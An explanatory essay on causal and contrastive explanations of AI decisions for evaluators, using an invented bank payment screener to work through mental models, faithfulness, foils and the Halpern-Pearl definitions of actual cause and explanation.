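# Causal and contrastive explanations of AI decisions for the people who evaluate them

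## What an evaluator needs from an explanation

Explainable AI is the part of computer science that tries to make the outputs of AI systems intelligible to people. Some of its methods describe a whole system, and others explain a single output, such as a refused loan, a flagged scan or a chatbot's answer. A causal explanation gives the factors that produced an output, and a contrastive explanation gives the reason the system produced that output rather than another. Engineers use such explanations to repair systems, and loan applicants use them to find out what to change. Evaluators have to judge whether a system's outputs or behaviour are acceptable. They base their judgements on the picture they already have of how the system behaves, so they need explanations that show them where that picture is wrong.

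Evaluators include testers, auditors and raters. Testers feed a system new inputs and inspect the outputs. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) describes algorithm auditing in much the same way, and notes that it requires no knowledge of the design. Auditors of the most capable models have a wider role, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information. Raters express preferences about a model's outputs, which developers use as training signals. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases and flawed reasoning among the reasons raters can introduce systematic error into those signals.

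Professionals who check a system's advice are evaluators too. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives guidance on medical software that falls outside the legal definition of a device. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), one condition for this exemption is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

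The European Union's AI Act is more explicit about what the human must know. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, providers must supply a high-risk system so that its overseers can understand its capacities and limitations, detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", and interpret its output correctly. To detect unexpected performance, overseers need an expectation to compare it with. The providers' duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

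Psychologists call the source of such expectations a mental model. Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that the mind builds small-scale models of reality and uses them to anticipate events. An evaluator's mental model is their picture of how a system behaves, which they use to predict what it will do. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) describes mental models as partial, evolving and sometimes inaccurate. It separates functional models, which cover how to use a system, from structural models, which also cover how it works.

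People build these pictures from very little evidence. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked survey respondents how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and asked again. They write the second answer as b(x | x′, f), the person's belief, after seeing model f's response to question x′, that f will answer question x correctly. They collected 18,972 such examples across 79 tasks. For most randomly paired questions, the belief did not change.

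People's generalisations about a model can fail to match its abilities. Suppose two models both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. The second is at least as good on every question. But a user who concludes that it can do all mathematics will also give it single-variable problems, and will get a higher error rate than from using the first model only for arithmetic. In the survey data, the largest models of the time did worse in this respect when mistakes were serious, because short interactions had left people overconfident about them. Those models are now well out of date, and a tester with a week to spend is in a better position than a respondent who sees one answer, but the tester still generalises from the outputs they have seen to the many they have not.

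### A payment screener

A small invented system makes the gap easy to inspect. A bank's payment screener has four yes/no inputs:

- A: the account is new
- B: the payment is large
- C: the address is foreign
- D: there is a prior complaint

The screener passes a payment unless C is true or A and B are both true. If it does not pass the payment, it blocks it when D is true and otherwise sends it for review. Here A, B and C are true and D is false, so the output is "review".

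The evaluator believes that the screener holds back a payment only if the account is new and the payment is large ("A and B"), but the actual rule is "(A and B) or C". D does not affect the decision, so the eight combinations of A, B and C cover every case in dispute.

| A: new account | B: large payment | C: foreign address | Screener | Evaluator expects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no | no | no | pass | pass |
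| no | no | yes | **hold back** | **pass** |
| no | yes | no | pass | pass |
| no | yes | yes | **hold back** | **pass** |
| yes | no | no | pass | pass |
| yes | no | yes | **hold back** | **pass** |
| yes | yes | no | hold back | hold back |
| yes | yes | yes | hold back | hold back |

The belief gives the wrong prediction in three of the eight rows, those where the address is foreign but A and B do not both hold. The case at hand is the bottom row, where the belief is right, so the evaluator sees the "review" they expected and is reassured.

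Studying that output more closely would not help. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign "pass" or "hold back" to eight rows. Seeing the screener hold back the bottom row eliminates half of them, and the remaining 128 include both the true rule and the evaluator's rule. Watching more payments helps only if they include rows on which those two rules differ. Suppose 2% of the bank's payments carry a foreign address. The evaluator's mistaken rule then predicts at least 98% of the traffic correctly, and an evaluator who watches 50 payments drawn at random has at least a 36% chance of seeing no error.

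### Justifying, describing, correcting

Suppose the evaluator asks why the screener sent this payment to review. Someone could reply that large foreign payments from new accounts are often fraudulent, so a person should check it. That reply is a justification, meaning that it gives reasons to think the output is right. It doesn't show why the screener chose this payment, because the same reasons would hold if the screener had picked it at random.

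A description gives what drove the output. Here, the description would be that the foreign address was enough to hold the payment back, that the new account and the large sum together were also enough, and that the payment was sent to review instead of being blocked because there was no complaint. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) express the difference as two questions, "why did this behavior manifest?" and "why is this behavior correct?", and limit their account of AI explanation to the behaviour's origins.

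Justification has legitimate uses. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, points out that someone may understand how an algorithm works and still want to know how it fits with a legal or moral code. The review also accepts persuasion as a goal of explanation, but only as a consequence of understanding how the AI works and what mistakes it can make. Evaluators need the understanding to come first. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that people receiving an explanation do not aim to be persuaded that a decision is correct, even when it is, and that a system built to persuade has incentives that conflict with theirs.

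The remaining aim, correcting the evaluator's expectations, depends on who is asking. "A foreign address is enough by itself" helps an evaluator who believed otherwise but is useless to a colleague who wrote the rule. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) starts by requiring that an explanation be relevant to the listener's mental model as well as to their question, so the robot's software needs some representation of what the person falsely believes. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment on which explanations best update users' understanding of a translation system. It compares speech transcripts and highlighted error spans against giving no explanation.

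A good description of a system does not guarantee better oversight of it. Rismani and colleagues had 48 people write a cover letter with an AI writing assistant. Beforehand, one group watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other watched a video that also explained how it works. Some of the assistant's suggestions contained planted spelling and grammar mistakes. The group that learned how the assistant works did better on a check of their understanding, but they accepted more faulty suggestions per word. Their letters also had more errors per word, a moderate effect (d = 0.67, or two thirds of a standard deviation).

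Rismani and colleagues suggest overtrust as the reason. The evidence is fairly thin because the analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory, the fuller video was more than twice as long as the other, and the results of an eight-person pilot had pointed the opposite way. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the assumption that understanding a system better automatically helps people catch more of its mistakes.

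### Interventions, counterfactual inputs and attributions

To find out what drove an output, an evaluator usually has to change something. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of what would normally determine it. Suppose most of the bank's customers with foreign addresses also have new accounts. Comparing past payments with and without foreign addresses would then mix the effects of address and account age. Changing only the address field of a single payment isolates the address's effect. A tester with access to the screener's code could also intervene inside the system, by forcing its internal "hold back" flag to "no" while A, B and C all still hold. The payment would then pass. Formal definitions of what caused a particular output rely on hypothetical interventions like these.

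A counterfactual input is a changed version of an input, run to see whether the output changes. Changing A to "no" in the payment at hand makes the account an old one. Under the evaluator's belief, the output should then be "pass", but the screener still returns "review", so a single query refutes the belief. Changing B also refutes it. Changing C does not, because A and B still hold and the screener returns "review", as the belief predicts. Changing D turns the output into "blocked", which an evaluator who understands the complaint rule already expected. Two of the four single changes expose the error, but an evaluator who suspects nothing has no particular reason to try either. Whether they do also depends largely on which other output they have in mind as the contrast, "pass" or "blocked".

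Feature attribution scores each input by how much it contributed to an output. A common form is a heat map that shades the words of a text by their importance. An attribution for the decision to hold this payment back might give C the highest score, A and B smaller ones, and D nothing. The evaluator would learn that the foreign address contributed to the decision, which contradicts their belief. They would not learn whether it is enough by itself or only adds weight to the other two, which is what their predictions get wrong.

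People tend to fill gaps in an explanation without noticing. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people who were reading explanations of an AI model's decisions on credit-limit increases. The participants generally interpreted an explanation's contents correctly, but when they wanted information it didn't contain, they often invented an assumption about how the explanation worked and drew the answer from that. Giving them more explanations, on a dashboard or through a chatbot, did not reliably correct the misreading.

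Nine interviews are too few to show how common this is. In a follow-up online study with 316 participants, Xuan and colleagues tested a chatbot that pointed out what the current explanation could not support before it gave another. Participants became significantly better at recognising unsupported inferences.

### Faithful or merely plausible

An explanation can also be wrong about the system. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties that researchers on language-processing systems had often conflated. A plausible explanation convinces people, while a faithful one matches what in fact drove the model's output. "This payment is out of line with the customer's usual spending" would satisfy most bank staff, but the screener has no input for usual spending, so the explanation cannot be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible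 but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

A correct argument for the right answer can still be unfaithful. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) adopts a definition from the researcher Camburu in which faithfulness concerns the model's own decision process, regardless of whether the reasoning about the task is sound.

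Evaluators cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that if evaluators understood the model well enough to check the explanation against it, they would not need the explanation, so asking people to rate explanations measures plausibility. Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. In Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment, a heat map highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the nicer-looking maps and would make better decisions, although every map was false about what the model had used.

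The difficulty is worse with language models, because a model's self-explanation, its own account of why it gave an output, is fluent whether or not it is true. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way these models learn favours plausibility. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still says that researchers can assess faithfulness only through proxies, each with its own assumptions, because they cannot observe the decision process directly.

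The assumptions can fail even in a system as small as the payment screener. One popular proxy is erasure, which removes the input that an attribution ranks highest and checks whether the output changes. Removing the foreign address (C) from this payment leaves the output at "review", because A and B are still enough. The test would therefore count against an attribution that was right to rank C first. It assumes that inputs contribute independently, which Jacovi and Goldberg identify as an assumption behind heat maps in general. They conclude that strict faithfulness is probably unattainable, since any explanation simpler than the model loses information, and that researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness.

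An explanation that is accurate but incomplete can still mislead an evaluator. "The screener held this back because it was a large payment from a new account" is true of this case, where those two facts were enough to hold the payment. But it is also plausible and repeats the evaluator's mistaken belief, so it will strengthen that belief.

Jacovi and colleagues propose a standard that would catch this. They consider an explanation successful if the mental model it produces meets no contradiction in further cases, and they treat faithfulness as a useful but not strictly necessary means to that end. The weakness of this standard is that the result depends on which cases the evaluator checks. An evaluator who checks a hundred more large payments from new accounts will find no contradiction, even though a small payment from an old account with a foreign address would reveal one immediately. Jacovi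 and colleagues accept that any such search is limited, and they leave society and regulators to decide how extensive it should be.

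## Establishing which contrast the evaluator is asking about

An evaluator who asks why the payment screener returned "review" usually has some other output in mind. Philosophers call the actual output the fact and the alternative the foil. People often leave the foil unstated, and a reply that addresses the wrong one can be true but useless. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, give the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton. Asked why he robbed banks, Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. That explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leaving them alone.

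Foils matter because nobody can give all the causes of anything. The philosopher Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, describes a car crash whose causes include an icy road, a bald tyre and a drunk driver, but also the birth of the driver's grandmother. People asking for an explanation therefore need ways to indicate which causes they want. One way is to ask why one thing happened "rather than" another, which restricts the answer to causes that would not also have been part of the alternative's history. For example, Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford or Uppsala, because Monash University invited him. He also went because he liked places with good friends and plenty of trains, but the answer leaves this out because it would also have been a reason to visit the other cities.

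Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question and says that context determines which question a given wording expresses. He splits the question into the fact, a set of alternatives to it, and a standard for what counts as a relevant reason. The psychologist Hilton (1991) adds that explanations follow the rules of conversation, so they should be relevant and informative as well as probably true. He gives the example of asking why the US dropped the atom bomb on Japan. If the questioner means "rather than on North Korea in 1951", a good answer is that in 1945 the US did not have to fear nuclear retaliation from Japan's allies. That answer would be strange if the questioner wanted to know why the US used the bomb at all.

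*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) brought this work to AI researchers by surveying more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. The first of its four main findings is that people ask why P happened instead of Q, not just why P happened.

Van Bouwel and Weber, whose view Miller reports, think this goes too far. They hold that people also ask plain questions out of curiosity, which call for an unbroken causal chain with no foil. *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) disputes a stronger thesis, that the truth of an explanation depends on a contrast supplied by the context. Evaluators don't need to settle this dispute, because they need the foil only to pick out which true causes are worth telling them.

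Lewis also keeps plain questions because some processes are random. The actual outcome of a random process has the same history the other outcome would have had, so "why this rather than that?" has no answer. This applies to language models that choose their words by a random draw. If a model gave "approve" a 60% chance and "refuse" 40%, someone can explain those odds, but not why this draw came out as "approve" rather than "refuse".

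### The Difference Condition

The philosopher Peter Lipton gave the standard definition of a contrastive answer. His Difference Condition, which Miller quotes, requires an explanation of why P happened rather than Q to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q, meaning Q's failure to happen. *Making a Difference* illustrates this with two men, Smith and Jones, of whom only Smith developed paresis, a late complication of syphilis. If only Smith had untreated syphilis, that explains the contrast. If Jones had it too, Smith's syphilis is still a cause of his paresis, but it doesn't explain why he developed paresis and Jones didn't.

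The condition also repairs a fault in Lewis's account. Suppose both Monash and Oxford had invited Lewis. The Monash invitation would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford, so it passes Lewis's test, but it doesn't explain his choice. Lipton's condition excludes it because Oxford sent a corresponding invitation.

The payment in the screener example has a new account (A), a large sum (B), a foreign address (C) and no prior complaint. The foil decides which of these facts belong in the answer:

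- **Review rather than pass:** the answer cites A, B and C, since C alone was enough and so were A and B together.
- **Review rather than block:** the answer is that there was no complaint. A, B and C would have been in the history of a blocked payment too, so they drop out.

A foil can therefore make an answer much shorter. Miller gives the example of a program that classifies insects and spiders. To explain why it labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", it is enough to mention the six legs, whereas a complete explanation of "beetle" would also have to cover things like eyes and wings. The shorter answer can also be more useful. Lipton imagines that a car is belching black smoke and its owner is given a complete scientific explanation of the smoke. Many of the causes in that explanation also make the engine run, so removing one might just stop the car. An explanation of why the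 car is smoking rather than running normally is much more likely to help the owner fix it.

When the questioner gives no foil, "why P?" can be read as "why P rather than not-P?", but Miller reports Lipton's objection that answering this amounts to giving every cause of P. For the screener, "not review" covers both "pass" and "blocked", so the answer has to mention all four inputs. *Making a Difference* traces this problem to the number of ways something can fail to happen. For example, it is hard to say what would have been different if the runner Johnson had lost a race, but easier if Johnson had lost to Christie in particular.

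A foil also gives the explainer information about the questioner. People mostly ask about things they did not expect, so, Miller argues, the foil they name shows which part of the system they do not understand. Suppose an evaluator believes that the system holds back only large payments from new accounts. They expect "pass" for a small payment from an old account with a foreign address, but they see "review". The answer to "why review rather than pass?" is the foreign address alone, which their rule leaves out.

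This doesn't work with the original payment. The evaluator expected "review" and got it, so they have no surprising result to ask about. If they ask anything, it may be why the screener didn't block the payment, and answering "there was no complaint" would only repeat what they already knew. The foils people volunteer reflect the mistakes they have already run into.

Lipton admits that the condition is incomplete. It works well when there are two actual cases to compare, like Smith and Jones, but less well when the question is why the mercury in one thermometer rose rather than fell. A single payment with a single output is more like the thermometer case. Lipton suggests adding a counterfactual element, and Miller has since developed a formal model of contrast.

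Evaluators can often get around the problem by finding a second case, such as a payment that passed. Every payment that passes has a domestic address, so the foreign address will show up as a difference in any such comparison. Suppose the evaluator picks a large domestic payment from an old account. It differs from the payment at hand in account age and address. The evaluator expected account age to matter but not the address, and they cannot tell from this comparison whether the address was enough by itself. Lipton includes cases with several differences in his list of questions that his account leaves open.

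### Four ways to obtain a foil

**Asking the evaluator** gives the real foil without guesswork. It adds a step to every case, though, and Miller warns that getting people to state a contrast may be difficult or even infeasible. People also tend to dislike advice that arrives after they have committed to a decision, according to earlier studies cited in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025). This seems less of a problem for testers, who can write down the output they expect before each run. Asking typically fails in the case described above, where an evaluator predicted the right output from the wrong rule and so has no foil to offer.

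**Taking the system's runner-up** as the foil requires almost no extra work. The software uses either the second most likely output or, as algorithms that search for changed inputs commonly do, the output it can reach with the smallest change to the input. Buçinca and colleagues object that such a foil reflects the model and may have little to do with how people think about the task. The screener example supports their objection. Adding a complaint to the payment is enough to change "review" to "blocked", but changing it to "pass" takes two changes, a domestic address plus either an older account or a smaller sum. The nearest foil is therefore "blocked", and the resulting explanation does not correct the evaluator's mistake.

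**Inferring the foil from context** requires nothing more of the questioner, and people already do it in conversation. Speakers help by stressing a word. Someone who asks "why did you *fly* to Brisbane?" wants to know why you didn't take the train. Typed questions usually lack that cue. A wrong guess produces an answer like Sutton's, and because the answer is true and fluent, the questioner may not notice that it answers a different question.

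**Predicting what a person would have chosen** requires a second model, trained on people's past decisions. Developers have to collect new data for each task, and the model usually predicts what an average person would choose, who may not think like the person reading the explanation. In fields with official guidelines, such as medicine, the recommended option could replace the prediction.

### How people and language models guess the foil

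Besch and Gerstenberg tested what people rely on to infer a foil. They wrote 15 short scenarios, three versions each of five situations, and split 200 people into four groups. In one situation, Sally and Frank are in a room, and Sally opens the window. One group read the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose what the questioner meant: instead of Frank opening it, instead of leaving it shut, or instead of turning on the air conditioning.

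The other groups chose among the same three alternatives without seeing the why-question. Depending on the group, they judged which could happen next (before learning what Sally did), which was closest to what happened, or which could have happened instead. The researchers then checked which of these judgements best matched the foils the first group had picked.

"What could have happened instead" was clearly the best predictor of foil choice. Across the 45 options, its correlation with foil choice was 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what people expected beforehand. In a further analysis of individual choices, predictions based on prior expectation did worse than treating the three options as equally likely.

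Besch and Gerstenberg's explanation is that learning the outcome changes which alternatives people consider. If Frank wants cooler air and the air conditioning works better than the window, a reader may expect Frank to do something. Once they hear that Sally opened the window, they can guess that she was hot too, or was doing Frank a favour, and naturally ask why she didn't use the air conditioning. An explainer therefore shouldn't assume that the foil is whatever looked most likely before the outcome was known.

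The researchers gave the same tasks to four language models, sampling each answer 50 times. They compared each model's most frequent choice of foil with the most frequent human choice. Picking at random among three options would match the human choice in about 5 of the 15 scenarios.

| Model | Scenarios where its usual foil matched people's |
| --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 of 15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 15 |
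| Mistral-7B | 6 of 15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 of 15 |

Even the two better models did not choose their foils the way people did. Their judgements of what could have happened instead accounted for 31% (Llama) and 37% (GPT-5.2) of the variation in their own choice of foils, compared with 67% for people. In the analysis of individual choices, none of the three judgements predicted any model's foils better than chance. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that people who ask chatbots why-questions may need to state the foil.

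This advice takes little effort and is probably worth following, although the evidence for it is limited. The four models tested had to reply with a single letter, which left no room to reason, and stronger models have appeared since. The scenarios concern people's everyday actions, not the outputs of AI systems. There was also no real questioner whose intention could settle which reading was correct, so the human results show only which reading people favoured.

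### Building the explanation around a predicted choice

Buçinca and colleagues tried the fourth method in a large experiment. Participants read about a fictional person and chose the best of seven exercises for that person. Natalie, for example, is 62, retired and not very active, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggested pilates. In the contrastive explanation, participants read that many people would choose resistance training, which may build muscle better, but that pilates does more for flexibility. The ordinary explanation gave only the case for pilates, covering its intensity, benefits and fit with Natalie's preferences.

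To generate the contrast, the researchers scored each exercise y for each person x as w · g(x, y). The vector g records how well the exercise fits the person on intensity, goals and preferences, and the weights w express how much each of these matters. They learned one set of weights, wₑ, from an expert's rankings and another, wₕ, from the unaided choices of laypeople. The foil was the exercise with the highest score under wₕ, leaving out the AI's suggestion. They then compared fact and foil, one dimension at a time, using the expert's weights:

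Δ = wₑ ∘ g(x, fact) − wₑ ∘ g(x, foil)

The symbol ∘ means that each weight multiplies its own dimension. A positive entry in Δ favours the AI's suggestion, a negative entry favours the foil, and the explanation omits entries that are zero. The language model GPT-4 turned the result into prose.

The analysis covered 628 online participants in five groups. Everyone did five tasks without help, then 14 under their group's condition, then five more without help. The researchers measured skill by performance on the last five tasks, adjusted for performance on the first five. They simulated the AI to be right 71.4% of the time. Three groups saw contrastive explanations. The first group's used the predicted foil, the second's used a foil picked at random, and the third's used the participant's own choice, which they had to make before the AI gave its suggestion.

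| Condition | Correct afterwards, without help | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 32% | n/a |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 47% | 58% |

People who saw the predicted foil learned significantly more than those who saw ordinary explanations (p = 0.02), though the effect was fairly small (d = 0.35, about a third of a standard deviation). The evidence that the prediction itself mattered is weaker, because the predicted foil's advantage over a random one was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise from their list was a fairly sensible option.

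Using the participant's own choice, the true foil, did no better than using a predicted foil. It also left people feeling less competent and less in control. This is evidence against asking people for their foil, at least when they are using a system to make decisions.

While the AI was helping, accuracy was about the same with the predicted foil (56%) as with ordinary explanations (58%), and far above the 31% that people managed alone. The confidence interval for the difference between the two kinds of explanation does not rule out a modest loss of accuracy from using the predicted foil. The study used a single task with online workers and did not test whether the learning lasted. The researchers removed near-random performers only from the groups with AI, which may inflate those groups' accuracy relative to the no-AI group, though not relative to each other.

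The last column of the table matters most for evaluators. It shows that participants followed wrong suggestions as often with the predicted foil as with ordinary explanations. The study's design may partly explain this. Whenever the AI was wrong, it suggested the mistake laypeople were most likely to make, and the foil was another wrong answer that they were less likely to choose, so the explanation gave reasons for preferring one wrong answer to another.

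The explanations in this experiment corrected people's beliefs about exercise by contrasting the AI's choice with the one a person would make. An evaluator needs a contrast with the output they expected from the system, which can be different. Suppose a compliance officer thinks the bank should block small foreign payments from old accounts, but expects the screener to pass them. The screener sends one to review. A model trained on the officer's own decisions would predict "blocked" as the foil, so the explanation would be that the payment wasn't blocked because there was no complaint. But the officer wrongly believes that a foreign address doesn't affect the screener's output, and only the foil "pass" would reveal that mistake.

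## Deciding what counts as a cause of one output

Lipton's Difference Condition selects among the causes of an output, so an explainer has to know the causes before applying it. For the payment screener, anyone can find them by reading the rule, but software that explains larger systems needs a definition precise enough to compute with. The most influential definition comes from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who published it in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern revised it again in 2015, and the 2005 and 2015 versions give different answers for the screener.

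### The screener as a causal model

The definition applies to a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model, and endogenous variables get theirs from the equations. A context is one setting of the exogenous variables. If the equations contain no loops, the context determines the value of every endogenous variable.

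For the screener, a single exogenous variable U can stand for whatever determined the payment's details. It sets the four inputs A, B, C and D, with 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Two more equations describe the screener itself, where H is its internal "hold back" flag and the symbols ∨ and ∧ mean "or" and "and":

- H = C ∨ (A ∧ B)
- Output = "pass" if H = 0, "review" if H = 1 and D = 0, "blocked" if H = 1 and D = 1

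In the context u for this payment, A = B = C = 1 and D = 0, so H = 1 and the output is "review".

These equations work like assignments in a computer program. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged, so forcing H to 0 does not turn the foreign address into a domestic one. The notation (M, u) ⊨ [C ← 0](H = 1) means that in model M and context u, H would be 1 if someone set C to 0.

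In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl define the causes of a particular event using a model that already contains causal relationships. They argue that this is not circular because the model's equations hold general knowledge, such as the fact that lightning can start forest fires, and the definition uses this knowledge to work out what caused one particular fire.

### Where the but-for test fails

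Under the simplest test, which courts also use, a factor is a but-for cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. As shown earlier, changing any single input for this payment leaves H at 1, so no input is a but-for cause of the hold. The more specific outcome "review" has only one but-for cause, the lack of a complaint, and that does not explain the hold.

The same failure could let a discriminatory system pass an audit. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary bank that checks the credit of men who apply for loans and rejects all other applicants without a check. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and still rejected her. If her credit had been good, the bank would still have rejected her without checking it. By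 the but-for test, neither her gender nor her credit caused the rejection.

### The 2005 and 2015 definitions

Both versions keep the but-for idea but allow the test to take place in changed circumstances. Let X be the candidate cause, which can be one variable or several, x its actual value or values, and φ the outcome. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ in (M, u) if three conditions hold:

- **AC1:** (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. The candidate cause and the outcome both occurred.
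- **AC2:** The outcome depends on X under suitable circumstances. The two versions differ in what they allow here.
- **AC3:** X is minimal, so no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2. Without this condition, lighting a match and sneezing would count as a cause of a fire.

For AC2, the 2005 version divides the endogenous variables into two groups. Z contains X and the variables that carry its influence to the outcome, and W contains the rest. There must be a different value x′ for X, and some values w′ for W, such that:

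- **(a)** (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w′] ¬φ
- **(b)** (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w′, Z′ ← z\*] φ, for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z, where z\* stands for the actual values

Part (a) is the but-for test in changed circumstances (¬φ means that the outcome does not occur). Part (b) allows a change to W only if the outcome would still occur with X at its actual value. This must hold even if only part of the change is made and some variables in Z return to their actual values.

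Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, replaces both parts with one:

- **(aᵐ)** (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, where w stands for the actual values of W

Here W can be any set of other variables, but the person applying the test can only freeze them at their actual values. Part (b) then holds automatically.

Under the 2005 version, each of A, B and C is by itself a cause of "H = 1". To show that C is a cause, we put A in W and set it to 0, as if the account were old. H then depends on the address: [C ← 0, A ← 0] gives H = 0, and [C ← 1, A ← 0] gives H = 1. To show that A is a cause, we put C in W and set it to 0. Then [A ← 0, C ← 0] gives H = 0, and [A ← 1, C ← 0] gives H = 1 because the payment is still large. The argument for B is the same.

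The 2015 version rules out these moves because the account was not actually old and the address was not actually domestic. No single input passes, even with other variables frozen at their actual values. But changing A and C together gives H = 0, and so does changing B and C together. Changing A and B together does not, and the set of all three fails AC3 because it includes more than necessary. The causes are therefore the pairs {A, C} and {B, C}. Halpern calls the members of such sets parts of causes, and proves that every part of a cause under the 2015 version is a cause under the older ones.

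The 2005 list shows that the address mattered but doesn't distinguish it from the other two inputs. The pairs do, because both include C, the foreign address, so no change to the other inputs can release the payment while the address stays foreign. An evaluator can work out from this that a foreign address is enough by itself to hold the payment, but a plain statement of the rule would be easier to understand.

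The clause about "every subset" in part (b) fixes a mistake in Halpern and Pearl's original 2001 definition, which covered only the change to all of W at once. Suppose a new account makes a small payment with a foreign address, so that A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1. Only the address explains the hold. But setting B to 1 and C to 0 makes the hold depend on the account's age, so the 2001 version counts A as a cause. The 2005 version also covers changing C alone, which gives H = 0 even with a new account, so A does not count as a cause. Halpern presents the same problem with the same formula, (A ∧ B) ∨ C, in a story where A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots a prisoner dead.

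### Degrees of responsibility

In *Responsibility and blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) add a degree of responsibility to these judgments about causes. As Urbaniak and colleagues state it, a factor's degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other variables that have to change before the outcome depends on that factor. A but-for cause gets 1, since no other variable has to change, and a factor that is not a cause gets 0.

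For this payment, A and B each become decisive after one change, to the address. C also becomes decisive after one change, to either A or B. Each of the three therefore has a responsibility of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and D has 0. The measure shows how much backup an outcome had. In an 11–0 vote, for example, five other people have to switch sides before one voter's choice matters, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

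But like a feature attribution, the number doesn't show whether a factor was enough by itself. The address and the new account both score one half, although only the address was enough.

### Explanations depend on what the listener knows

A list of causes is not yet an explanation, because the listener may know some of them already. In the second part of *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl represent a listener's knowledge as K, the set of contexts that the listener considers possible. In the basic definition, the listener knows the model and is uncertain only about the context. X = x explains φ relative to K if:

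- **EX1:** φ is true in every context in K, so the listener accepts that it happened.
- **EX2:** In every context in K where X = x is true, it is a sufficient cause of φ. A sufficient cause meets AC1 and AC2 but may include unnecessary parts.
- **EX3:** X is minimal, so no smaller part of it satisfies EX2.
- **EX4:** X = x is true in some contexts in K and false in others, so it is news to the listener.

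For a colleague who knows the screener's rule and knows that it held a payment, but has not seen the payment, K covers the five combinations of A, B and C that lead to a hold. "The address was foreign" is an explanation, because C is a cause in every one of those combinations in which it is true. "The account was new" is not, because the payment might have been small and come from a new account with a foreign address, in which case the account's age would not have been a cause. "The account was new and the payment was large" is an explanation. The definition identifies both routes to a hold, which neither the 2005 list of causes nor the responsibility scores showed.

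If the colleague can see all four inputs, K contains a single context and nothing can satisfy EX4. Halpern and Pearl accept this result, arguing that such a person already knows why the event happened.

An evaluator may also see all four inputs but be wrong about the rule. Halpern and Pearl allow an explanation to include the part of the causal model that the listener lacks. They borrow an example from the philosopher Gärdenfors about a Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer after years of working with asbestos. Someone who knows about his job but not the danger needs to hear how asbestos is connected to lung cancer. Similarly, the evaluator needs to hear that a foreign address is enough for a hold.

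An explanation in this framework narrows K, the set of possibilities the evaluator considers. This can help an evaluator who doesn't know the rule, but not one who believes a false rule, because that evaluator has already excluded the true rule and narrowing K further cannot bring it back. Halpern and Pearl say that they largely blur the distinction between knowledge and belief, which causes a problem only when the listener is mistaken. The explainer would first have to find out, or guess, what the evaluator has excluded, then add the true rule to K and treat the evaluator as undecided between the two rules. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) describes a way to represent this indecision, using an extra exogenous variable whose value determines which model is correct.

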